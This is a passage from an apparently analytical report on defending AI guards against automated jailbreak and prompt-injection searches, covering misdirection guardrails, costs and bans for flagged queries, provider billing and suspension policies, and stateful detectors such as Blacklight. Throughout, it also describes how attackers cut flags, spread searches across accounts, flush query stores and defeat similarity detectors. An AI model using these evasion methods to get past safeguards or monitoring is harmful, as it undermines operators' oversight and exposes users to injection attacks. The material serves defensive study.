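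None of the three studies measured this harm. Zhao and colleagues report that ProAct left scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, exactly unchanged. But ProAct acts only after a refusal or a flag, which IFEval's ordinary tasks rarely cause. The result shows that ProAct does not interfere when nothing triggers it, but not how it affects honest users whose requests do. Li and colleagues had judges rate HoneyTrap's answers in 100 harmless conversations, with average scores between 7.1 and 8.4, but give no scores for the same models without HoneyTrap. Soosahabi and Namsani did not study honest users, though they accept that such users may sometimes need a clear refusal.

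An operator could reduce the harm to honest users by misdirecting only when it is very confident of an attack. Soosahabi and Namsani suggest waiting for a pattern of repeated malicious prompts and refusing in less certain cases. This protects someone who triggers the guard once, but it also gives the attacker several real refusals before the false signs of success begin. *Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (2025) proposes keeping the protected model's safe answer but adding vague bait and follow-up questions to draw out the user's intentions. An honest user would still get a real answer, along with some confusing extra text.

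Misdirection is worse for an email assistant because the person who reads the answer usually isn't the attacker. Suppose a supplier asks for a copy of an invoice, the user tells the assistant to send it, and the guard mistakes the supplier's email for an injection. If the assistant falsely reports that it sent the invoice, the user has no reason to send it another way. The operator could prevent this by telling the user what happened, but an attacker with a test account would see the same message.

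## Rate limits, charges and bans for flagged queries

An operator can also leave the guard's verdicts visible but discourage flagged queries by limiting how many requests a customer can send, charging for refusals, or closing accounts that trigger the guard too often. How well this works depends on how many of an attacker's queries the guard flags, which studies of attacks often omit.

### Why a flag costs more than a query

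Debenedetti and colleagues made this point about image classifiers in 2023. Earlier researchers had compared attacks by their total number of queries, as if every query cost the same. On a social network, uploading an ordinary photo costs almost nothing, but a photo that the filter flags can get the account suspended. The paper therefore measures the cost of an attack as

(total queries × base cost) + (flagged queries × cost of a flag).

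Every photo the classifier flags counts against the attacker, even if it is harmless, but harmful photos the classifier misses do not.

Debenedetti and colleagues used the rules of two social networks to estimate how many unflagged queries an account could make for each flagged one. Facebook restricted an account for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but let users put 1,000 photos in one album. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day. The researchers concluded that the ratio was at least 1,000 to 10,000 unflagged queries per flagged query.

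Existing attacks did not account for penalties for flagged queries. In tests, a standard image classifier flagged between 50% and 84% of the queries from each of five attacks. The Boundary Attack had the highest share, with 3,843 of its 4,555 queries flagged.

### Trading flags for other queries

Many of these attacks repeatedly search for the point between an accepted picture and a flagged one where the classifier changes its decision. The fastest method is to test the midpoint, discard half the range, and repeat. With 10,000 possible positions, this takes about 14 queries, and the classifier flags about half of them. An attacker can instead start at the accepted picture and move one position at a time until the classifier flags a query, which takes up to 10,000 queries but produces only one flag.

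The paper's title refers to a puzzle with the same structure, in which someone must find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall while breaking few eggs. With two eggs, they can climb in large steps until the first egg breaks, then go back and check the floors skipped in the last step. Searching 10,000 positions this way takes at most about 200 queries and two flags.

Debenedetti and colleagues rebuilt several attacks along these lines and compared each with its original version.

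| Attack | Search method | Reduction in flags | Unflagged queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT | One position at a time | 7.3-fold | 352 times as many |
| OPT | Two stages | 4.1-fold | 4.6 times as many |
| HopSkipJump | One position at a time | 1.6-fold | 1,419 times as many |
| RayS | One position at a time, stopping early | 2.4-fold | 3.4 times as many |
| RayS | Two stages, stopping early | 1.8-fold | 8% fewer |

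Across all their tests, the best versions reduced flags by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. The highest figure overstates the improvement because it comes from OPT, an old and inefficient attack. OPT's flags fell from 4,975 to 686, but the newer HopSkipJump already needed only 953.

Avoiding flags can easily take more queries than it is worth. Based on the published counts, the 7.3-fold reduction takes about 390 additional queries for each flag avoided, and the improvement to HopSkipJump takes about 3,300. An attacker would gain from either only if avoiding one flag were worth sending that many extra ordinary queries.

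The trade-off between total queries and flagged queries was better for RayS. Against a commercial detector of sexual images, the original attack made 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged, while the new version made 311, of which 79 were flagged. If each account were allowed only seven flags, as under Facebook's rules, the attacker would need 12 accounts instead of 25.

### Counting queries to language models

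*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) proposes a general framework for black-box attacks in which some queries count more than others toward the attacker's budget. Research on language models doesn't always make this distinction. The automated jailbreak paper *GASP* (2024) argues that the total number of queries to the target should be the main measure of the resources an attack uses. It compares its own success rate of 68% after 2,500 queries with an earlier method's 84% after 74,000.

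By that measure, *GASP*'s attack is far more efficient. But if a guard flagged all of *GASP*'s queries and only 3% of the other method's, the attack with 74,000 queries would produce fewer flags and lose fewer accounts. We can't tell from the published totals which attack would last longer on an ordinary account. The figure of 660,000 queries for Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ) against Anthropic's guard is also a total, so it has the same limitation.

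It is unclear whether attackers could reduce flags as much when searching for text, which they can't change in tiny steps.

### What each measure restricts

A rate limit on all queries slows an attacker even when the guard misses the attack, but it also restricts honest customers who send a lot of requests. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day per account, a search of 660,000 queries would take 660 days on one account, or ten days on 66 accounts.

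A limit on flagged queries doesn't affect most honest customers if the guard rarely flags them by mistake. A charge for flagged queries lets the attacker continue at a higher price. A ban stops one account, but Debenedetti and colleagues note that attackers can buy another, so the ban mainly costs them the price of a replacement.

Whether a rate limit counts refused requests can matter as much as its size. In June 2026, if a classifier blocked a request before any output, Anthropic didn't charge for it or count it towards its rate limits. An attacker could therefore probe the classifier with blocked requests for free, without reaching those limits. By November, Anthropic was counting every refused request.

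### Anthropic's charges for refusals

Anthropic has changed its billing twice. From 2 June, customers of the Claude API no longer paid for a refusal if Claude had generated no output, according to Anthropic's list of product updates, *Claude Platform* (2026). A week later, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explained in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic wanted to limit what fallback cost its customers.

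Anthropic partly reversed this on 24 September by resuming charges for three categories of refusal on all platforms, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Anthropic says on a help page that the purpose is "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards".

| Reason for the refusal | Charge if Claude has produced no output |
| --- | --- |
| Biological harm | Yes |
| Development of competing AI models | Yes |
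| Extraction of the model's reasoning | Yes |
| Cyber harm | No |
| Other areas of the usage policy | No |
| No named category | No |

If the classifier interrupts an answer, Anthropic charges for the input and for the text Claude has already written, regardless of the category. A customer who uses fallback pays for the second model's answer as well as for any chargeable refusal. Anthropic usually gives a credit so that the customer doesn't pay twice to store the conversation for reuse, but it gives none for refusals from Claude Haiku 5.5.

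Anthropic chose the three categories because it measures few false positives in them, and it may change the list as its classifiers improve. This protects honest security researchers from paying for mistaken refusals. It also means an attacker can still probe the cyber classifier without paying for requests that it blocks immediately.

The charge is small because a refusal costs the same as any other request. The sample refusal in Anthropic's documentation has 412 input tokens, which would cost about 0.4 cents at Fable 5.1's price of $10 per million. An attacker who triggered 330,000 such refusals would pay about $1,360, or $33,000 if each prompt had 10,000 tokens. An honest customer whose 412-token prompts were mistakenly refused ten times a day would pay about four cents a day for those refusals.

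A special fee for flagged queries could deter attackers more, but honest customers would also pay more for the guard's errors. At $1 per flag, the same search would cost $330,000, and the honest customer would pay $10 a day.

An attacker who practises injections on a Claude model pays for these refusals only if something in the text other than the injection triggers one of the three classifiers.

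### OpenAI's thresholds and suspensions

OpenAI relies more on suspending access. It warns in its documentation for cybersecurity models that it may temporarily revoke access when suspicious activity exceeds "defined thresholds", but it doesn't publish the numbers. A customer who wants access back before a seven-day period ends can ask OpenAI support to review the decision.

For GPT-5, OpenAI describes a more gradual process. OpenAI classifies requests by risk, and if an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, it returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a time limit, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to GPT-5. The warning gives an honest developer time to find the cause, but an attacker also learns from it that the account has been flagged.

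Keeping the threshold secret stops an attacker from planning to stay just below it. The attacker can still learn something about the threshold by using an account until OpenAI suspends it. This costs little if accounts are cheap and the threshold is fixed, so secrecy works better if the threshold varies or a person reviews the case.

A suspension can affect many people when a business serves thousands of users through one API account. OpenAI lets developers attach a *safety identifier*, a stable code for each end user, so that OpenAI can act against one person. In cybersecurity cases, it does so after warnings and human review. Without identifiers, OpenAI may suspend the entire organisation.

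If OpenAI detects a violation with high confidence, it can block a safety identifier from all its models, and it currently has no way to unblock identifiers. It also asks developers to keep blocked users from opening new accounts. A developer who fails to do this risks losing access for all their users, because OpenAI can still suspend an organisation for repeated violations.

On 20 October 2026, Anthropic introduced a similar system that lets platforms and resellers create a profile for each end customer, so that Anthropic can restrict or ban one customer instead of the whole business. Since 21 October, platforms and resellers have been able to look up whether Anthropic has restricted or banned a profile.

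### A hypothetical account budget

The effect of a ban threshold on an attacker depends on several numbers that companies don't publish. The example below uses the size and price of BPJ's search and assumed values for the rest.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries in the search | 660,000 | BPJ against Anthropic's guard |
| Queries per dollar | 2,000 | The same test |
| Share that the guard flags | 50% | Assumption, at the low end of the range for image attacks |
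| Flags before an account closes | 50 | Assumption |
| Price of a new account | $5 | Assumption |

The example also assumes that the operator closes each account at exactly the 50th flag and never links accounts, and that the attacker can continue the search on a new account without repeating anything.

The guard flags 330,000 queries, so the attacker needs 330,000 ÷ 50 = 6,600 accounts, which cost $33,000. That is 100 times the price of the queries. If the attacker could reduce flags 7.3-fold, about 905 accounts would be enough, and they would cost $4,525.

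Including the price of the extra queries makes that reduction look much less attractive. The next table assumes that the changes measured for OPT would be the same in a search for text, which nobody has shown.

| | Original search | 7.3-fold fewer flags | 4.1-fold fewer flags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged queries | 330,000 | 45,000 | 80,000 |
| Unflagged queries | 330,000 | 116 million | 1.5 million |
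| Accounts | 6,600 | 905 | 1,610 |
| Cost of accounts | $33,000 | $4,525 | $8,050 |
| Cost of queries | $330 | $58,100 | $800 |
| Total | $33,330 | $62,600 | $8,850 |

The largest reduction in flags nearly doubles the total cost, while the smaller one cuts it by almost three-quarters. A rate limit would widen this difference. With 905 accounts and 116 million queries, each account would need 128 days to make its roughly 128,000 queries at 1,000 a day. In the original search, each account makes only 100 queries before it closes, so the same limit has no effect. Limits on all queries and limits on flags work better together, because an attacker who avoids one is restricted by the other.

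The price of an account is probably the least certain number. If identity checks raised it to $100, the accounts for the original search would cost $660,000. Stricter checks would also exclude or delay some honest customers.

A large organisation can obtain thousands of accounts. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used 24,000 fake accounts* reports that Anthropic accused three AI companies of distillation, or using its models' answers to train their own. The alleged total is more than three times the 6,600 accounts in the example. The allegation is little evidence of how many accounts a lone criminal could obtain.

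### The same threshold for an honest customer

Suppose an honest business sends 1,000 requests a day and the guard wrongly flags 1% of them. The business gets ten flags a day on average and reaches the limit of 50 in five days. Anthropic's newer misuse classifier had a flag rate of 0.05% in its trial. At that rate, the same business would reach the limit in about 100 days, but one that sends 100,000 requests a day would reach it on the first day.

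If an account's flag count never resets, false flags will eventually close any busy account. The operator could instead close accounts that receive 50 flags within one day. A business that averages ten false flags a day would almost never reach 50 by chance if the flags were independent. But false flags often come in groups. If a developer's prompt template resembles an attack, or a toxicology laboratory asks about poisons all day, the guard may flag hundreds of harmless requests in an afternoon.

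A daily limit also lets the attacker reuse accounts. If each account makes 49 flagged queries a day, 100 accounts can produce 330,000 flags in 68 days. The attacker would spend $500 on accounts instead of $33,000, but the operator might update the guard during that time.

An operator could also look at the share of requests that the guard flags. In the example, the guard flags half of the attacker's queries but only 1% of the honest customer's. To bring the share down to 1%, the attacker would have to make 33 million queries in total, which would cost $16,500. Using the share is fairer to large customers, but a small customer can easily have a high share by accident, since two mistaken flags in four requests give the same 50% as the attack.

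Honest users may also add to their own count of flagged queries by trying again. OpenAI says that a notice about an extra check doesn't by itself mean a user broke the rules, and it advises people who think a blocked request is allowed to retry with a narrower scope and less detail. If every blocked retry counts towards a suspension, people who follow this advice could be worse off than those who give up.

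### Practice that adds no flags

These measures affect only queries that the operator can see and attribute. As Debenedetti and colleagues note, an attacker who practises on a substitute system adds no flags at the target. The final attempts may still trigger the target's guard, but FAR.AI's transfer attack needed only 40 attempts per harmful request. Even if the guard had flagged all 40, an attacker who wanted only one answer would have stayed below the example's limit of 50.

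To train a copy of the target's guard, an attacker needs examples of what the guard flags. Debenedetti and colleagues note that collecting these examples gets queries flagged, as a direct attack does, although they didn't measure how many flags it would take. Once the attacker has a good copy, they can practice on it without triggering more flags from the target.

Attackers may also be able to practise without penalty on a guard that is sold as a separate service. The commercial image detector in the 2023 paper cost the same for every query, since its customers were expected to send it sexual images. Someone building an email assistant likewise has good reason to send malicious text to Prompt Shields or Model Armor, so a vendor that banned customers for this would ban people who were testing their own defences.

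Ban thresholds also matter less when an attack needs few queries. Nasr and colleagues' search, which had access to more than the guards' verdicts, typically beat each of four injection guards within 46 queries, so it would usually have finished before the 50th flag. An injection attacker might therefore lose no accounts at a threshold where BPJ's operator loses thousands.

### When the flags fall on the victim

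In a direct attack, the guard flags the account of the person who wrote the text. With the email assistant, a malicious message triggers the guard while the recipient's account is in use, so an operator that counts the flag against that account punishes the victim.

If the limit is 50 flags per account, an attacker might be able to cut someone off from their assistant by deliberately sending them 50 obviously malicious emails for the guard to flag. If the operator counts flags for a whole company, the attacker could reach the limit by sending one email to each of 50 employees.

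Users can also be charged for text they didn't type. Anthropic checks that text too, so an email about dangerous laboratory methods could cause Opus 5.5 to return a refusal that the recipient pays for. The charge for one email would be tiny, but a wrongful ban could do much more harm, especially if it applied to an OpenAI safety identifier that nobody can unblock.

The operator could count flags against the sender instead, but an attacker can send each email from a new address. The operator could also ignore flags caused by incoming mail. That would protect victims, but it would let an attacker practise by sending emails to their own test account, where the flags would be ignored too.

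A more cautious operator can reserve automatic bans for text that users type themselves. When incoming mail triggers the guard repeatedly, the operator can quarantine the messages, warn the user, and have a person review the account before restricting it. This gives an attacker with a test account more time, but it doesn't let a stranger get a user banned by sending them emails that trigger the guard.

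## Detecting related queries within and across accounts

A ban threshold depends only on the number of queries that a guard flags. An automated search usually tries one text, changes it slightly and tries again. *Stateful detection* looks for these sequences of similar queries, so it can expose an attack even when the guard passes many of them. *Batch-level monitoring* examines many interactions together, as they arrive or afterwards, and can look for campaigns that span several accounts. Researchers developed stateful detection for image classifiers, and other researchers soon found ways around it.

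### Comparing a query with the account's history

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed recording each account's recent queries. For every new image, the detector calculates the average distance to the 50 most similar images that the account has already sent. If the average is too small, the operator closes the account.

An attacker could easily defeat a direct comparison of pixels, because shifting or brightening a picture changes nearly every pixel. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network to turn each picture into a list of 256 numbers, so that altered copies of one picture get similar lists. They set the detector's threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary images sent in random order.

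The detector made attacks harder but did not prevent them. The Boundary Attack still succeeded every time, after an average of about 14,700 queries and 288 detections, so an attacker would have needed almost 300 accounts to produce one altered picture. The detector caught the attack once every 51 queries, which is the fastest rate possible because it needs 50 earlier images for comparison.

Chen and colleagues then attacked their own defence by disguising the queries so that they looked less alike but still produced useful answers. The best version succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 detections on average. When the detector compared pixels instead of the 256 numbers, the same attack triggered only 12.

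Closing an account also gives the attacker feedback, because it shows that the latest query was too similar to earlier ones. Chen and colleagues suggest delaying the ban, for example by closing accounts only when they reach certain query counts. With one such schedule, an attacker could make at most 10% more queries per account, so the best attack would still need about 88 accounts.

The method can't detect an attack prepared on a substitute system. It also assumes that the attacker wants to alter one particular picture. An attacker content with any misclassified picture could send unrelated ones, and the classifier in the test, which was right 92% of the time, would get one wrong after about 13 attempts. The sender of a malicious email has similar freedom, because any wording that makes the assistant forward the report will do.

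### One store for all accounts

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) assumes that attackers can easily get more accounts. Chen's detector clears an account's history after each detection, so an attacker can open a new account and continue from the same point. In the paper's tests, Chen's detector flagged fewer than 2% of the queries in an attack. When the operator merely rejected the flagged queries, 78% to 100% of attacks still succeeded.

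Blacklight instead compares each query with a store of recent queries from every account. It cuts a picture into many overlapping segments, converts each segment into a code with a one-way function, and keeps a small set of these codes (50 in the tests) as the picture's fingerprint. Nearly identical pictures share most of their codes. The function uses a secret value, so attackers can't calculate the codes themselves. Earlier programs had used similar fingerprints to find spam and plagiarised source code.

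Blacklight rejects matching queries and leaves the account open. An honest customer loses one answer instead of the whole account, and an attacker gains nothing by moving to another account. But this works only if the detector catches nearly every query in the attack, because the attacker can learn from those that get through.

In the original tests, Blacklight detected four of the five attacks within two to six queries and flagged more than 90% of their queries. It took just under 40 queries on average to detect the fifth, the Boundary Attack, and flagged a smaller share of its queries. None of the attacks succeeded within the limit of 100,000 queries.

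The store would eventually fill up, so Li and colleagues suggest emptying it every day or two. They estimate that if an attacker waited for each reset, the fastest successful attack would take about three years.

### Attackers who learn what counts as similar

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) found that attackers could learn from rejections. A rejection shows that a query was too close to an earlier one, and an answer shows that it was different enough. The paper adapted six existing attacks to use this information.

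On a set of small images, none of the six original attacks had beaten Blacklight, but the adapted versions succeeded between 81% and 99% of the time. Feng and colleagues tested two other defences that reject similar queries. For every combination of defence and dataset, at least one adapted attack succeeded 99% of the time or more.

The attacks were also cheap. One needed about 900 queries against an undefended classifier and about 1,500 against Blacklight. At the prices commercial services charged, the additional queries cost from under $1 to about $18.

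Chen's detector failed even against attacks that nobody had adapted to it, because newer attacks need so few queries. An attacker could succeed with two to 21 accounts, including one used to learn how the defence worked. The attacks that needed only two or three accounts had an easier goal, since any wrong label counted as success.

Feng and colleagues tightened Blacklight's threshold until its false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Combining two detectors left success rates between 63% and 95%. They also considered answering similar queries with random labels, but expected an attacker to recognise the random labels from their distribution.

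Adding a stateful detector to a guard gives attackers a second verdict to learn from. Making the detector's rejections look like the guard's would hide some of this feedback. Waiting hours to act on a detection would hide more, but an attacker might finish a short search before then.

### Looking at the whole sequence

Blacklight checks whether a new query closely matches any single earlier query. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Query Provenance Analysis*, argue that an attacker who avoids close matches still can't easily hide the structure of the search. Their system links each new query to the most similar earlier ones and examines the resulting network. An attacker typically tries several variations of one image, moves to a better image, and repeats, so the network grows like a tree, while ordinary queries form scattered groups.

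The system first uses simple statistics to discard most harmless queries, then applies a neural network to the links. It keeps suspicious groups in memory longer than others, which helps against slow attackers. Feng's adapted attacks succeeded 4% of the time against it, compared with 78% against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA, another similarity-based defence. The system flagged 0.04% of harmless queries.

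These results are much better, but Feng and colleagues designed their attacks for the earlier defences. Blacklight had also stopped every attack until someone designed one for it. An attacker who knew about the network might search in a way that leaves a less regular pattern.

### Honest users who repeat themselves

To catch queries that have been altered more heavily, a detector must treat less similar queries as related, so it also flags more queries from honest users. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit on how well any detector of this kind can do.

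In a one-dimensional version of their simplest model, the detector sorts queries into bins and flags a query that falls into the same bin as an earlier one. Suppose *f* is the false positive rate, and *q* is the chance that a random alteration moves a query from the centre of its bin into another. The share of altered queries that the detector catches can be no higher than

1 − *q*(1 − *f*).

If *f* is 0.1% and *q* is 32%, the detector catches at most 68% of the altered queries. If the attacker doubles the typical size of the alterations, *q* rises to 62% and the limit falls to 38%. A false positive rate of 10% would raise that limit only to 44%.

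Hooda and colleagues proved a more general version for detectors that use a similarity threshold. They also tested Blacklight and PIHA on two image collections and found that catching more attack queries always meant flagging more harmless ones. But attackers can't keep increasing the alterations. Chen and colleagues found that some kinds of disguise made the attack fail almost every time, because the answers no longer revealed enough about the original picture.

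Some honest users send similar queries all day. A security camera, for example, may send thousands of pictures of the same car park. To distinguish such users from attackers, *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, June 2026) also looks at how the classifier's confidence changes over time. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, so the confidence values tend to follow a trend. The camera's pictures don't depend on the classifier's answers. The detector first groups similar queries, then uses a standard statistical test to check whether each confidence value depends on earlier ones.

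The researchers tested 100 sequences of each type, each 50 queries long. The table shows how many sequences each detector flagged, first for small images and then for larger ones.

| Type of sequence | Blacklight, standard settings | Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | Lee and colleagues' detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks | 100 / 100 | 53 / 41 | 100 / 100 |
| Unrelated pictures | 0 / 18 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
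| One picture with random noise | 97 / 76 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Camera stills | 100 / 96 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Blacklight could catch every attack or leave the camera alone, but not both. The new detector did both in this test.

The evidence that it resists adaptive attacks is weaker. Lee and colleagues ran two of Feng's adapted attacks on 20 pictures from each collection, and neither succeeded against the part of the detector that measures similarity. However, both attacks also failed against standard Blacklight on the small images, where Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% and 98%, so the 2026 versions may have been less effective. Lee and colleagues also did not test an attacker who tries to hide the trend in the confidence values.

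Looking for a trend would probably help less with language models. Suppose a developer writing instructions for an email assistant tests 200 versions of one prompt in an afternoon, changing a sentence each time. A text detector with Chen's settings could close the account at the 51st version, and one that needs only a single close match, like Blacklight, could reject the second. Unlike the camera, the developer is carrying out a search, reading each result before writing the next version, so the results may improve steadily, as an attacker's do.

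The operator needs some other sign of an attack, such as how often the injection guard flags the queries. The guard would rarely flag harmless instructions for summarising email, but it might flag half the queries in an attacker's search. The flag rate wouldn't distinguish an attacker from a developer who is testing the guard. The operator could let developers register their tests in advance, although an attacker might register too.

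### Evidence from text and language models

Feng and colleagues included a small test on text, in which the attacker replaced words with synonyms to make a classifier misjudge film reviews. Blacklight reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to zero on 100 reviews. A preliminary attack adapted to Blacklight raised the rate to 78%, changing 20% of the words on average. The classifier was a version of BERT, like three of the four injection guards that Nasr and colleagues attacked, so the result is somewhat relevant to those guards. But an injection must also make the assistant act, and it might stop working if a fifth of its words were changed.

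Ordinary requests to language models also contain far more repetition than a random collection of pictures. An application may send the same 2,000 words of instructions with every request, adding only a short message from the user. A detector that compared whole requests would match nearly all of them with each other. To avoid this, it would have to separate the fixed instructions from the new text, which is easier for the application's developer than for the model provider.

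The effectiveness of detection also depends on the length of the search. Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ) produces the repetition that stateful detectors look for. If a text detector closed each account after 51 queries, BPJ would need about 12,900 accounts to make its 660,000 queries, which would cost roughly $65,000 at $5 per account. Nasr and colleagues' search, which also had access to scores and outputs, typically needed no more than 46 queries, too few to trigger a detector with these settings.

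Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, measured detection over several turns of one conversation with a language model. His program runs on a proxy, a server between an application and the model, and looks for suspicious phrases without using a second language model. Each turn gets a score between 0 and 1. Averaging these scores would miss a persistent attacker, because four turns that each score 0.5 have the same average as one. Corll therefore calculates the score for a conversation mainly as

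highest turn score + 0.45 × share of turns with a suspicious phrase + 0.15 × (number of categories of phrase − 1).

The proxy blocks the request if the total reaches 0.7. Four turns that each score 0.5 for the same category have a total of 0.95, while a conversation with one such turn in four reaches about 0.61 and passes.

The program caught 90.8% of 588 attack conversations and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 10,066 harmless ones, nearly all of them real conversations with ChatGPT. However, Corll assembled almost all of the attacks from sentences that fitted the categories his program looks for, which probably made them easier to catch. The program caught none of the attacks in two other collections that lacked such phrases, one in which the requests escalate gradually and one based on social engineering.

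Attacks made up about 5.5% of the test, so about four in five flagged conversations were real attacks. If only one in 10,000 conversations were an attack, fewer than one in 100 flags would be correct at the same error rates. An operator could use such flags to select conversations for a closer check, but not to ban people automatically.

Corll's program would also block some honest users who repeat themselves. It adds 0.7 to the total when someone sends four similar messages in a row, each at least 20 tokens long, and that is enough to block the conversation even without a suspicious phrase. The developer could trigger this with the fourth version of the prompt. The program doesn't compare conversations, so both the developer and an attacker could avoid the block by starting a new conversation for each version.

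Some companies already monitor more than single conversations. OpenAI's cybersecurity checks look across a customer's traffic, and Anthropic's claim about 24,000 fake accounts suggests that it can link accounts that appear separate. Neither example shows how well the monitoring works, and Anthropic's figure covers only the accounts it says it found. The UK AI Security Institute recommends batch-level monitoring, but its test of BPJ didn't measure how soon monitoring would have ended the search.

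### What an injection campaign leaves behind

With an indirect injection, the operator may see the attacker's practice, the final emails, both or neither.

| What the attacker does | What the email assistant's operator can see |
| --- | --- |
| Practises on test accounts for the same assistant | Many related emails in one or more inboxes |
| Practises on the same guard, bought from its vendor | Nothing, though the vendor can see the queries |
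| Practises on a downloaded substitute | Nothing |
| Sends the same email to many users | Close copies in many inboxes |
| Rewrites the email for each user | Loosely related emails, if it can recognise the connection |
| Sends one email to one user | A single email |

The operator has the best chance of detecting attackers who practice on the assistant itself. A test inbox that receives 40 versions of an instruction to forward a report looks very different from an ordinary inbox. The operator has to compare the incoming emails, because the text the account's owner types may be the same harmless request for a summary each time.

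If an attacker refines an email containing a prompt injection against Microsoft's Prompt Shields, then sends the final version to a user of another company's assistant, Microsoft sees the earlier attempts but the assistant's operator sees only the final email. The companies could share fingerprints of suspected injections, but these would include texts from customers testing their own defences.

When an attacker sends the same email to many people, a store shared by all inboxes is much more useful than one for each account. If 1,000 users each receive one copy, no single account's store would find a match, but the shared store would find one at the second copy. The operator might wait for 20 copies to reduce false alarms, then remove the copies that assistants haven't read yet. This wouldn't protect users whose assistants had already read the email.

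Many harmless emails, such as newsletters, receipts and password notices, also arrive in thousands of copies, so the operator could look for matching emails that contain instructions to an assistant or lead assistants to take the same unusual action. If 30 assistants suddenly try to send files to one outside address, the operator can connect the attempts even when the emails share little wording.

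An attacker can make matching harder by using a language model to write a different email for each victim. The trade-off that Hooda and colleagues describe applies again, because a detector broad enough to connect the rewritten emails may also connect ordinary invoices from different suppliers. The attacker also loses some reliability, since each rewritten email might fail for its own reasons.

A single email to a single victim leaves no sequence to detect. Corll's program checks text returned by tools as well as user messages, so it could examine an email that the assistant reads. But if that email scores 0.5 and the other nine turns in the conversation are harmless, the total is 0.545, which is too low for the proxy to block it. The operator then depends on the guard's verdict on that email and on limits on what the assistant can do.

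### Resellers, privacy and stored queries

A shared store makes having many accounts less useful to an attacker, but only within one company's service. An attacker can divide a search between the company that makes a model and cloud platforms that also sell access to it. Each company would see only part of the sequence unless the companies combined their records.

Resellers create the opposite problem. A detector that treats all of a reseller's customers as one user may find similarities between strangers who use the same template and punish all of them. OpenAI's safety identifiers and Anthropic's customer profiles can separate these customers if the reseller labels them correctly, but neither reveals when one attacker has signed up under 20 names.

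A busy reseller's traffic can also hide an attacker's slow search. Chen and colleagues considered a store that keeps only an account's last 10,000 queries. An attacker who flushed it with unrelated queries before each of 97 detections would need about 970,000 queries, which would have cost about $1,500 at the time. If the reseller's other customers sent 100,000 requests a day, they would replace the store's contents about every two and a half hours, so the attacker could wait three hours between queries and pay nothing for flushing.

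A longer history makes waiting less practical. If the operator kept each query for 100 hours and the attacker paused to avoid all 97 detections, the attack on the image classifier would take more than a year. Waiting is more realistic against an injection guard. If the store resets daily, an attacker who needs 46 queries and sends one a day could finish in less than seven weeks without matching a stored query.

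Storage is cheap enough to keep more query history. Chen and colleagues estimated that 100 hours of history for a customer who constantly used Google's image service at its maximum rate would take 5.5 gigabytes and cost at most 14 cents a month. Privacy is a bigger concern, since prompts and emails may contain medical details, business plans or passwords. Chen and colleagues warn against keeping users' queries longer than necessary, and their detector stores 256 numbers for each picture instead of the picture itself.

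Blacklight's one-way codes reveal less than a readable copy, but anyone who has the secret value can check whether a particular text is in the store. Replacing the secret value at each reset limits this, but prevents the operator from comparing new queries with old ones. To match emails across several companies, an assistant's provider would have to use the same secret value for every company, and some customers may refuse to have their confidential mail compared with other companies' mail.

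Promises about data retention can prevent an operator from comparing queries. For an organisation with Zero Data Retention, OpenAI can't compare today's request with last week's unless it keeps something derived from the text, such as a fingerprint. An operator could instead record only the time, the account and the guard's verdict. Those records would reveal an account with hundreds of flags, but not whether the flags came from versions of one injection or from unrelated mistakes.
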